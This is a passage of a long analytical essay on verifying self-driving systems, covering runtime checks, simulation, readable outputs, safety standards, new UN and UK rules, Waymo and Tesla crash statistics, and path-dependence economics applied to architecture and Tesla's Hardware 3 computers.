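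Aurora writes some traffic laws into its software as invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. For example, the truck must stop at a red light. Copying people would be a poor way to learn to obey stop signs, because many drivers roll through them. When the law gives no exact answer, such as how quickly to slow down after another driver cuts in, the software learns from expert drivers.

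Like other runtime checks, an invariant depends on perception. If Aurora's software reads a red light as green, the rule will not apply and the truck may drive into the junction.

Aurora predicts that developers of pure end-to-end systems will have to add such rules one at a time, and that any system described as end-to-end "isn't, or won't be, in practice." Aurora competes with these developers, so its prediction warrants some caution, but Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system," which is consistent with the prediction.

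Waymo has gone further by making the check itself partly learned. Its onboard validation layer enforces physical limits and traffic law, and blocks paths that risk a collision. The layer uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, and reasoning techniques inspired by generative AI.

Using AI here is sensible because engineers can write a braking limit in a line of code, but judging whether a path risks a collision requires predicting what other people will do, and simple rules do that badly. A learned check can probably handle many situations that no RSS rule covers, but the developer loses the simplicity that made a proof possible and has to test the check like any other learned component.

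Waymo calls the layer independent, but it also says that the component that proposes the car's path produces "signals for trajectory validation." If the layer relies on these signals, one error could affect both the path and the check.

The effect of shared errors can be large:

P(dangerous path gets through) = P(dangerous path) × P(check misses it, given a dangerous path).

Suppose the driving software proposes one dangerous path every 10,000 miles and the check misses 1% of them, so one gets through every million miles. If 20% of the dangerous paths result from perception errors that the check shares, it misses all of those and 1% of the rest, or about 21% in total. A dangerous path then gets through about every 48,000 miles.

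Testers could easily overlook this, because the check will still catch 99% of the bad paths they insert into correctly perceived scenes. They also have to test it on paths that result from the driving software's own mistakes.

### Simulation and counting failures

Closed-loop simulation works with every architecture, but the computing it requires depends on the system's input. A planner that takes an object list needs only a pedestrian's simulated position and speed. A monolithic network needs images realistic enough for it to react as it would on the road. Waymo's structured outputs reduce the computing needed for simulation, and the company can also generate camera and lidar data from them.

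A simulation that supplies only object lists doesn't test perception. It can show whether the planner brakes for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, but not whether the car would detect her. Developers of modular systems therefore also need simulated sensor data, though not for every test.

Waymo has run tens of billions of miles in simulation and judges the driving with a model called the Critic. Waymo says that without the Critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework." But Waymo builds the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model. If that model has learned something false about how cyclists behave, the driving software could rely on it, the simulated cyclists could conform to it, and the Critic could approve the result. Comparing simulated traffic with recordings from the road would help reveal such a mistake.

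Developers can also test a system on a fixed list of scenarios. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that engineers may end up adjusting the system until it passes the listed scenarios, in which case passing is weak evidence that it can handle similar ones. This risk exists for every architecture.

Statistical testing needs no information from inside the system, but showing safety from deaths alone takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Developers have therefore looked for more frequent events to count, such as disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over because the software made an unsafe decision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a company can record very few disengagements by driving on easy roads. They also doubt that near-accidents predict accidents in the rare, difficult cases that matter most.

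The European Commission presented research on other warning signs in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, an index of documents from vehicle regulators. The data contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A measure of following distance scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, meaning it would rate a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision, which also accounts for how fast two vehicles are approaching each other, scored 0.832.

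Regulators could collect such measures quickly from any kind of system. But these measures may miss detection failures, which are particularly important in automated driving. A car can keep a safe distance from every vehicle it detects and still hit one it failed to detect.

### Does a readable report explain the action?

Developers can test a monolithic network in simulation, count its failures and add checks around it. They can also train the network to output what it detects, as Tesla reportedly does. These outputs would make the network easier to inspect if they reflected what caused the car to drive as it did.

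Let h stand for the network's internal numbers. The network calculates its action from them, a = g(h), and its report separately, r = s(h). If engineers change the report from "red" to "green," the truck's action won't change, because it isn't calculated from the report. In a strictly modular system, the planner calculates a = g(r), so the same change can make the truck move.

A hybrid system may use both the report r and an embedding e to choose an action a, so that a = g(r, e). Engineers can change r, keep e fixed and measure how much the action changes. However, the changed report then contradicts the embedding. Training may never have included that combination, so the result may not show how the network normally uses the report.

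When an action doesn't use a report, frequent agreement between the two is weak evidence that they are connected. If the network and the truck are both almost always right about the light, the report and the action will usually agree even if they are otherwise unrelated, because both follow the real light. The network's errors are more informative. If the truck usually stays put when the network wrongly reports a green light as red, the report and the action probably share a cause. If the truck usually drives off, the action depends on some other reading of the light.

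A good network makes few such errors, but engineers can provoke more of them in simulation by adding glare or partly covering the signal. If the report and the action fail together across many kinds of provoked error, engineers have a reason to trust the report when they investigate a real failure. They still can't be sure that the real failure had the same cause as the provoked ones.

A correct report is useful even without this evidence, because a runtime check can use the report to stop the truck at a red light regardless of how the network chose its action. For this, the developer only needs to show that the report is accurate and that it isn't usually wrong at the same time as the network's driving.

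### What the standards require

The main industry standards deal with different kinds of failure. ISO 26262 suits systems with defined parts, because developers following it assign safety requirements to components and test them separately. Its usual software tests fit neural networks poorly. For example, engineers often measure what share of the code a test has run, but a neural network runs nearly the same code on every image. A single photograph could therefore run almost all of the code while revealing very little about what the network has learned.

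When Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their paper in 2017, no standard covered the safety of a car's driving decisions. ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses hazards that occur even when every part works as designed, such as when a detector misses pedestrians in low sunlight. Developers must look for the conditions that trigger such hazards and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this kind of reasoning to AI components. It covers their safety requirements, the data used to train and test them, and monitoring after release.

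UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the whole autonomous product. It requires a safety case and lists the topics the case must address, but it doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a design. A developer of a monolithic network could in principle satisfy ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600, but would have to rely more on data, simulation and whole-vehicle tests, and assessors might find its argument less convincing.

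### The new UN and UK rules

The UN's forum on vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible simulation, track and road tests, continuous monitoring and a device that records safety-relevant data. One of the two texts that set out the rules, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, according to a United Nations (2026) notice dated July 30.

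The wording of these rules doesn't favor any architecture. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that the rules center on the safety case, set no numerical performance limits, and require no specific technology. Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, also calls the regulation technology neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

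Readable stages would make some of the duties easier to meet. The draft that Sidley analyzed requires manufacturers to investigate safety-relevant events and learn from them, and a log like the one in the green-light example shortens that work. A proposed amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation tool. A developer that tests only with simulated images would have to consider how differences between those images and real ones might affect its network.

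The UN rules don't automatically become law in the United States. Sidley points out that federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, which makes them very different from a flexible safety case. The US road-safety regulator is instead updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027.

Britain plans to judge automated vehicles mainly by how they behave. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally. The government's consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes the standard of a careful and competent human driver, which it describes through behaviors such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. An examiner can observe most of these behaviors from outside the system.

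Respondents to an earlier call for evidence also suggested transparent decision-making. The government drafted principles on two matters specific to automated vehicles, but these concern staying within the limits of a vehicle's authorization and designing it for the territory where it operates. The consultation closed in September, and the government intends to put the final principles before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), a trade body for insurance brokers.

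Britain also opened a permit route for driverless taxis in May 2026. Wayve and Uber's London service hasn't used it, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). The service's cars operate under private-hire licenses, which legally require a human driver. This doesn't show that Wayve's architecture was the obstacle, since a company may have many reasons to start with a driver.

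The UN rules may not stay neutral. In October 2026, Japan proposed that regulators consider specific requirements for end-to-end systems, which it defines as a single AI model that performs the whole driving task. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal says it is difficult to follow such a system's decisions, reproduce its behavior and find the root cause of an accident. Japan also recognizes advantages, including flexible responses to traffic and less dependence on detailed maps.

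Later that month, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI through the manufacturer's own processes, such as how it manages data, validates models and controls changes. Regulators would not need special tests for AI products or have to reapprove a vehicle after each model update, so this would probably suit developers of monolithic networks better. Japan wants regulators to identify the problems with end-to-end systems and discuss possible requirements before they amend any rules.

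## What does the road record show so far?

A developer that can't show how its network makes decisions can still cite its cars' driving record. So far only Waymo has a long driverless record that outsiders can check. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, with about 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

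### Waymo's crashes and human ones

Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human rates come from police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is one crash but adds to both drivers' records. Nationally, this raises the human rate from 1.9 crashes to 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

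| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and the intervals from the counts. The intervals treat the human rates as exact, so they reflect only chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes. An error in the human rate could matter more. For example, about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to correct for this. Without the correction, the calculated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

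Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund. They started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering several companies. Removing duplicates, events that weren't crashes, and crashes that happened off public roads or with a person driving left 736. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

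Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period. Its crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas (a ratio of 0.32, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40). Its injury crash rate was 81% lower (0.19, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.32), but that estimate is based on only 14 Waymo crashes.

Teoh and colleagues think their method may overstate Waymo's crash rate, because the records show police involvement in only 68% of the crashes they judged reportable. But the records also show it in 16% of those they judged not reportable, a much larger group. By these percentages, police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 the researchers counted. Raising Waymo's rate in proportion would still leave it about 64% below the human rate.

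The two comparisons show almost the same reduction in injury crashes, but they use very different crash rates. Waymo's human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.49. The IIHS researchers used whole urban areas and didn't correct for unreported crashes. They also left out Waymo's most minor injuries, which gave Waymo a rate of 0.28 instead of 0.67. Waymo's higher rate is still 55% below the lower human rate, which is the comparison least favorable to Waymo.

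Insurance claims are a third source of evidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, covering 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, so newer cars account for little of the difference.

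### Which crashes remain

Waymo's advantage is greatest at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, against an expected 404 for human drivers. The advantage is much smaller for rear-end crashes, where Waymo had 88 injury crashes against an expected 169. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of human drivers'.

In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars were usually the ones hit. Their rate of running into the vehicle ahead was 91% lower than for human drivers. Their rate of being hit from behind was only 40% lower, and the interval for the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate (0.35 to 1.03) includes 1, which would mean no difference. Perhaps a careful driver can do little about an inattentive one behind. Waymo's cars may also brake when people don't expect it. The crash counts aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

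The IIHS study covered 50 million miles, too few to compare Waymo with human drivers on some rare types of crash. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% higher than the human one, but the interval ran from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's longer record is enough to settle the comparison for cyclists, with 9 injury crashes against an expected 65.

Some of the reduction in injuries comes from Waymo's cars often being empty, as they were in nearly half of their crashes in the IIHS study. Empty cars can't explain most of the reduction, though, because airbags deploy whether or not the Waymo is occupied, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82%.

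### Has Waymo passed the test for deaths?

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June, 3.7 million short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed if there were no deaths. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles through March, so its cars averaged about 560,000 miles a day from April through June and probably passed 275 million in early July.

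But people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco and killed a passenger in one of them. Shaban reported that this was the first fatal US collision to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat. The Waymo was empty and stopped in traffic when another car hit it from behind, a company spokesperson told NBC Bay Area. Police arrested the speeding driver for vehicular manslaughter, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents.

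In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of an empty Waymo, and another vehicle then ran over the rider and drove away. Boing Boing (2025) reported that police were looking for that driver. Waymo told the federal regulator that its car was slowing for a right turn and yielding to a pedestrian, according to the report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. In Dallas, an SUV struck a pedestrian and threw him into the path of a Waymo, which had already begun to slow. Police said nobody was at fault, according to EVwire.

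None of these accounts blames Waymo, but the San Francisco and Tempe crashes belong in the comparison because the human death rate also includes deaths in crashes where the driver did nothing wrong. Dallas is outside the five areas in Waymo's comparison. By Kalra and Paddock's method, Waymo would need about 578 million miles with only two deaths to show that its death rate is below the human rate.

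Their national death rate also includes rural highways, which are very different from the streets where Waymo drives. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison, because they show that human drivers in the same areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about six times per 271.3 million miles. Waymo's category for serious injury or death contains three crashes, presumably including those in San Francisco and Tempe. Waymo has therefore had two or three fatal crashes, unless a missing police report kept another out of the category.

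If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers, they would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time, and three or fewer about 15% of the time. The evidence favors Waymo but doesn't meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Waymo also says it has too few miles to report a separate result for deaths.

### New software every few months

The 275-million-mile test also assumes that the software stays the same. Federal crash reports collected by Platform Aeronaut list Waymo's software as "Version 10" in October 2025 and "Version 11" in May 2026. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo would need about 16 months to drive 275 million miles, so even its fleet can't test one version's death rate from scratch before the next version arrives.

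Waymo can test for injuries much faster. Its fleet drives about 3.9 million miles a week. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes, and Waymo, at its average rate, would have fewer than three. If a new version were as dangerous as a human driver, the difference would probably be clear within a week or two of using it across the fleet, but by then the cars would have had a dozen or more extra injury crashes.

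Crash data from a large fleet can show how often a system already on the road injures people, even when inspection of the system is limited. But that data doesn't exist yet when the developer decides whether to release the system. Waymo calls its crash comparison retrospective and says it uses its safety framework and safety case to decide on releases.

Waymo pools crashes from all its software versions, arguing that dividing the miles would weaken the statistics. That is true for deaths, but Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 alone, which is plenty for comparing injury rates between versions.

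Crash rates can also miss a dangerous fault that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing lights and extended stop arms, and Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025. The federal regulator opened a query in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said every car had the corrected software. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so the fault would have no effect on its injury rate. The case is also a reason not to rely too much on inspection, since the fault occurred even though Waymo had readable outputs and a validation layer meant to enforce traffic law.

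### What Tesla's 10 million miles include

Tesla gave no breakdown of the 10 million autonomous robotaxi miles it announced on December 2, 2026. Kothari notes that they may include supervised rides or testing before paid rides began. If all of them were unsupervised, Tesla's total has grown by 9 million since early September, which would require each of the roughly 1,300 cars now in its fleet to have averaged nearly 80 miles a day. Robotaxis can drive farther than that in a day, so the pace can't be used to determine which miles Tesla counted.

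These miles are separate from the roughly 17 billion that Tesla's customers have supervised. If all 10 million were driverless, they would be enough for a useful test. Human drivers would have about 32 injury crashes over that distance by Waymo's benchmark for Austin, so Tesla could show a large improvement by publishing its driverless miles and crashes by city.

Tesla's earlier claim was much weaker evidence. In July, its AI chief cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents," according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026). Average human drivers in Austin would have about a 29% chance of covering that distance without an injury crash, and "notable" has no standard meaning in crash reporting.

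The definition of a crash can greatly change how safe a company appears. In the IIHS sample, Waymo had 488 reported crashes, including supervised ones, but the researchers thought a reasonable person would have reported only 89 of them to the police. Counting only those 89 cuts the crash rate by more than 80 percent. Until June 2025, federal rules required companies running driverless cars to report any physical contact. The reporting threshold is now closer to the one for human drivers.

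The main figures in Tesla's safety reports for its supervised software cover crashes severe enough to deploy airbags or similar restraints. Tesla counts a crash if the software was active within five seconds of impact, while the federal order uses a 30-second window. If the software steers into the wrong lane, and the driver takes over and hits another car ten seconds later, only the federal window would include the crash.

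Tesla has defended its five-second rule as conservative because it includes crashes that happen after the driver takes over. The rule does include many of these crashes, and a longer window would also include crashes that the driver caused alone. Counting only severe crashes probably matters more than the length of the window, and is reasonable if the human benchmark does the same.

Critics can also misuse the federal data. Most reports about driver-assistance systems concern Teslas, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile. For driverless cars, only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) needs no mileage because it compares each group's mix of crash types, but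 a company could have the same mix as Waymo and ten times as many crashes per mile.

### Could crash rates show which architecture is safer?

If Tesla published complete data showing a driverless injury rate three times Waymo's, differences between cities alone could explain the gap. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, while most of Tesla's robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida. Comparing each company with local human drivers would help, but it wouldn't fully adjust for the companies' choices about which streets to use and when to suspend service.

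Waymo's cars also have lidar and radar, which Waymo considers indispensable, and use detailed maps prepared in advance, while Tesla relies on cameras. If a camera-only car hits a pedestrian in the dark, a modular car with the same cameras might have hit her too.

People outside the car can also affect its crash rate. Waymo's cars can request help from remote staff in unusual situations. After the Santa Monica collision, according to the NTSB, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions for moving to the curb. A crash rate therefore reflects both the software and any remote help, and the amount of help may vary by company.

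Cruise and Waymo would make a better comparison for some of these purposes, because both ran driverless cars in San Francisco and Yoshida describes both as modular. Among the driverless crashes that the IIHS researchers considered reportable, Cruise's car was the likely or possible main contributor in 22% of its 41 crashes, and Waymo's in 16% of its 64. With so few crashes, that difference could easily be chance. Cruise also published no usable mileage, so even these two can't be ranked by crash rate.

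Comparing crashes before and after one company changes its architecture would be more informative. Tesla could do this in the same cars when it replaced its hand-written rules with a single network. But customers were supervising both versions, and they may have paid less attention as the software improved. Waymo's driverless cars don't have that problem. If Waymo published injury crashes by software version as it merges its specialized modules into larger models, outsiders could see whether the rate changed. They would also need to know what else had changed in the same release.

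## Are developers locked in, or can they change architecture?

Tesla, Waymo and Mobileye have all replaced large parts of their driving software, which is evidence against the idea that early investment locked them in. But a company can replace its software and still be stuck with the cars and safety records it built up around the old version. Economists have debated why early choices last since the 1980s, and their debate helps distinguish these possibilities.

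### Why QWERTY survived

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asks why keyboards still have an awkward layout whose original purpose has disappeared. Christopher Sholes, who built an early typewriter, rearranged its keys by trial and error so that the metal arms carrying the letters would jam less often. By the 1890s, other typewriters had better ways to prevent jams. But touch typing had developed on QWERTY machines, so offices bought QWERTY because trained typists knew it, which gave new typists a reason to learn it too.

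David identifies three conditions behind this lock-in. First, the parts of the system had to fit together, because a typist's skill was worth little on the wrong keyboard. Second, the system became cheaper to use as more people adopted it. Third, typists couldn't easily undo their investment in learning. Makers of rival machines switched to QWERTY because changing the order of the keys cost less than retraining typists.

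Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modeled how an early lead grows. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, a survey of the debate, reproduces a version in which technique A is better at first and technique B is better in the long run. If n people have already adopted a technique, the next adopter receives

A: 10 + 0.1n
B: 4 + 0.3n

The first adopter would get 10 from A or 4 from B, and chooses A. That raises A's payoff to 10.1 and leaves B's at 4, so the next person also chooses A, and so does everyone after that. A hundred adopters of A receive 1,495 in total, but would have received 1,885 if they had all chosen B.

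Chance can decide which technique wins when neither is better. In Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, half the adopters prefer technique A, half prefer technique B, and they arrive in random order. With Puffert's numbers, a person's preference for a technique adds 2 points to its value, and each earlier adoption of that technique adds 0.1. Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, even people who prefer B choose A, so B never gains another user.

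According to SoftBank Vision Fund, every leader in self-driving used a modular design in 2017. In Arthur's model, such a lead would be permanent, but the industry has since moved toward end-to-end training. In that model, a technique improves only when people in the same market adopt it. Learned networks instead improved because researchers outside the car industry were using them for language and images, which made them more attractive to self-driving developers that had never tried them.

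In Arthur's model, each adopter also chooses only once, and nobody owns the techniques. A self-driving developer chooses for its whole fleet, so if it expects technique B to be better eventually, it can accept some bad years and collect the later gains itself.

### Is a lasting choice a mistake?

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that a choice can last without being an error. It may still be the best one available, or it may have turned out worse than an alternative whose advantages nobody could have known at the time. The choice was an avoidable mistake only if people knew of a better option that was worth its cost and still didn't take it. Liebowitz and Margolis think this is rare, because anyone who sees the gain has a reason to pursue it. For example, a company that owned the better technique could sell it below cost to early adopters and raise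 the price later.

A firm that is locked in to an old system may still be right to keep it. Suppose the old system costs $60 million a year to run, while a better one would cost $40 million a year to run plus $30 million a year to pay off its purchase. The firm should keep the old system, even though it would buy the new one if it were starting today, because switching would waste $10 million a year.

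QWERTY may not involve much of a loss either. Puffert reports that Liebowitz and Margolis found serious problems with the experiments behind the rival Dvorak keyboard's reputation, and cited studies that put its advantage at no more than 2–6%. But Puffert thinks they never answered David's explanation of how QWERTY won, which depended on who taught typing. He also argues that history can matter even when nobody made an avoidable mistake, because in the interesting cases people usually couldn't foresee the results of their choices.

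Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) applies the theory to the choice of reactor design. Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, dominate the market, although Cowan reports that they are considered inferior to other types. He attributes their dominance largely to early adoption and heavy development, which the US Navy paid for because it wanted reactors for submarines. A reactor's design affects what happens when its cooling fails, so a choice that suited submarines also influenced the safety of power stations. Later buyers may still have chosen sensibly, since a power company would have had to pay for a rival design to catch up.

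A carmaker can send a new driving network to a car overnight, as long as the car's computer can run it, whereas a power company can't replace a reactor's design after building it.

### Four developers and their networks

Tesla made the clearest break from the modular design in 2024, when it replaced its hand-written rules with a single network. The company kept its cars and cameras, and Nebot and Berrio Perez note that it trained the new network on recordings from its fleet. Tesla's earlier investment therefore helped it change architecture instead of locking it in. This is still path dependence, because a company without the fleet would have found the same change much more expensive.

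Waymo also moved toward end-to-end training, but kept more structure. Waymo describes three large components that do the work of its many former modules:

- The Sensor Fusion Encoder produces the object list and embeddings from the sensor readings, and it handles fast reactions.
- The Driving VLM is the vision-language model for unusual scenes, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane beside it may be clear, but this component can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.
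- The World Decoder uses the outputs of both to predict what other road users will do, produce detailed maps and propose a path.

Because Waymo trains all three components end to end, the encoder learns which details about an object help the car drive well. In early self-driving systems, a programmer decided what to record about a vehicle, such as its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Timothy B. Lee, writing in Understanding AI, suspects that Waymo now uses a method from one of its 2024 papers, in which the network learns its own format for describing each object. For a pedestrian, this description, called an embedding, might include the position of her head, arms and legs. Waymo still produces a compact, readable list of objects and road features alongside the embeddings.

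Waymo had already tried something closer to a monolithic design. EMMA, a research model it published in 2024, used Gemini to propose a path directly from camera images, though it could also output objects and road features. It was poor at spatial reasoning and needed too much computing to be practical in a car. Waymo then used a similar model as one component of a larger system.

Mobileye calls its design a compound AI system, which its *Compound AI* (2025) defines as several specialized models working together. One of them is now an end-to-end perception network. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz's *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* says this network takes in 32 camera images and outputs every object around the car. Mobileye's older method detected objects in flat images, then merged duplicates and converted the results to three dimensions in separate steps.

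The new network also has an output that gives control commands directly. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argued mathematically against end-to-end driving in 2016, and they still think this output would fail too often to drive a car by itself. They accept it as a redundant component because other parts of the system can catch its mistakes.

Wayve has remained closest to its original idea. Lee links the safety subsystem in Wayve's diagram to an "Emergency Reflex" that the company described in a 2024 blog post. Wayve wrote that it improves this reflex through simulation and could supply it with data from other types of sensors. Lee found no details of how the subsystem works, so it could be anything from a separate network to an extra output of the main network.

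Lee concludes from these designs that the companies differ less than they say. He argues that if Waymo removed its Sensor Fusion Encoder, the rest of its system would closely resemble Tesla's and Wayve's. He also expects that Wayve, as it prepares to sell its software, will add sources of information that are easier to test, if it hasn't already.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, found similar signs at Tesla. They point out that Tesla's screens show drivers the surrounding vehicles and that the company had bought 2,000 lidars, presumably to create correct answers for training. They infer that Tesla's network may have one output for driving and another for describing the scene. Training on both could reduce the data the network needs. For example, a tractor at the side of the road doesn't affect the car's path, but learning to detect it there helps the network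 detect one blocking the lane.

This was a competitor's guess, but it fits Merritt's account of readable outputs at Tesla. Even if the guess is right, the companies differ in a way that matters for verification. Waymo uses its readable outputs to check proposed paths, while the Tesla outputs Merritt described don't affect the driving.

### What still divides them

Waymo presents its design as a practical choice. Anguelov says the company prefers a few large components because they simplify development, but adds that there is "no consensus yet if it should be one component." Dolgov told Lee that a monolithic design is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Lee reports that Waymo's concerns are speed, accuracy and the difficulty of validating a black box.

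Tesla and Wayve expect simpler systems to win, citing the "Bitter Lesson," the observation that simple methods with more data and computing often eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. If they are right, Waymo's extra structure will eventually limit its performance. But Lee notes that Waymo can remove the encoder if it stops being useful, so Waymo doesn't have to decide in advance whether they are right.

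Mobileye objects that a network that copies drivers also copies their common mistakes, so Tesla had to remove recordings of rolling stops from its training data. In Mobileye's view, this moves the hand-written rules from the driving software into the software that selects the data, where engineers have fewer established ways to find bugs.

Combining sensors in one network may also slow learning from the sensors that are harder to interpret. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz analyze an artificial task with three sensors, each of which independently gives a wrong answer with probability ε. A developer that trains a separate system for each sensor and takes a majority vote gets an error rate of about 3ε², or 3 in a million when ε = 1/1,000. A single network with all three inputs first learns to use the sensors that are easy to interpret, such as lidar. These soon give the right answer 999 times in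 1,000, so the network has few examples left from which to learn the harder camera task. Its error rate can therefore stay near 1 in 1,000 for about a thousand times as long as the camera task would take to learn alone.

This proof is about a toy problem. Waymo combines its sensor data early and has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It might do better still with separate channels, but the evidence doesn't show that combining data early prevents a system from being safe.

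Mobileye also doubts that collecting failures from a fleet is fast enough. In a 2024 essay, it considers a million cars that each drive for an hour a day, and 1,000 types of rare situation that each cause one failure per billion hours of driving. Across the fleet, that adds up to one failure a day. To make failures ten times rarer, the developer has to find and fix 900 of the 1,000 types, which Mobileye estimates would take about three years.

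That is too optimistic even on the essay's own assumptions, because each repair makes the next failure slower to appear. When only 101 types remain, the developer waits about ten days for one to occur. The expected total is

1,000 × (1/1,000 + 1/999 + … + 1/101) ≈ 2,300 days,

or more than six years. If a few situations caused most of the failures, progress would be much faster. The essay acknowledges that nobody knows how rare failures are distributed.

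These disagreements are about engineering, but each company's position also suits what it already owns. Tesla has a large fleet and favors learning from it, while Waymo has lidar on every car and favors precise measurement. Their public statements can't show whether these views led to the investments or now persist because of them.

### The cars already on the road

Changing the hardware in cars that customers have already bought is much harder than changing a network. Tesla put its Hardware 3 computer in cars made between 2019 and early 2023 and told buyers that these cars had everything they needed to drive themselves one day. In April 2026, Elon Musk told investors that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability" (Quartz, 2026).

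The main limit is memory bandwidth, the speed at which a computer can move data between its memory and its processor. Hardware 3 moves 48 gigabytes a second and Hardware 4 moves 384, according to Sina Auto's *HW3老车主体验满血FSD有戏了！民间大神手动把特斯拉HW3硬件升到HW4* (2026). At 30 camera frames a second, the older computer can move 1.6 gigabytes per frame and the newer one 12.8. If the computer has to read the whole network from memory for every frame, the newer one can run a network eight times as large.

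Estimates of the number of affected cars range from 3.5 million to 4 million. Axios' *Teslas are aging like old smartphones you can't upgrade* (2026) cites an analyst's calculation that upgrading 1 million of them at $3,000 to $5,000 each would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. At the same price per car, upgrading 3.5 million would cost $10.5 billion to $17.5 billion. The lower figure is about four times what investors have put into Wayve.

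The work is feasible. By August, an independent team had converted a 2022 Model 3 to the newer computer, according to Sina Auto. The team reused the camera cables with adapters but had to replace all the cameras. Musk has proposed "microfactories" in major cities to do such conversions, according to Miami Herald's *Elon Musk just made an admission about Tesla*. But by July he would not commit to a plan, according to Electrek's *Tesla still has no real plan for Hardware 3 owners promised FSD* (2026). *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October Tesla skipped a highly ranked question about free upgrades but answered lower-ranked ones.

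Liebowitz and Margolis's rule for old equipment may explain why Tesla hesitates. Many owners paid up to $15,000 for the self-driving software years ago, so an upgrade would bring in little new revenue. Tesla would gain mainly by settling lawsuits and adding cars to its robotaxi fleet. In the meantime, it has made a reduced version of its software for the older computers, adapting the part that is cheaper to change, as happened with the typewriters.

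Tesla is locked into Hardware 3, even though it no longer builds cars with it and wouldn't choose it today. Choosing it may not have been an avoidable mistake, since nobody knew in 2019 how large a network driverless cars would need. Tesla's promise to customers is harder to defend because it depended on knowing that size.

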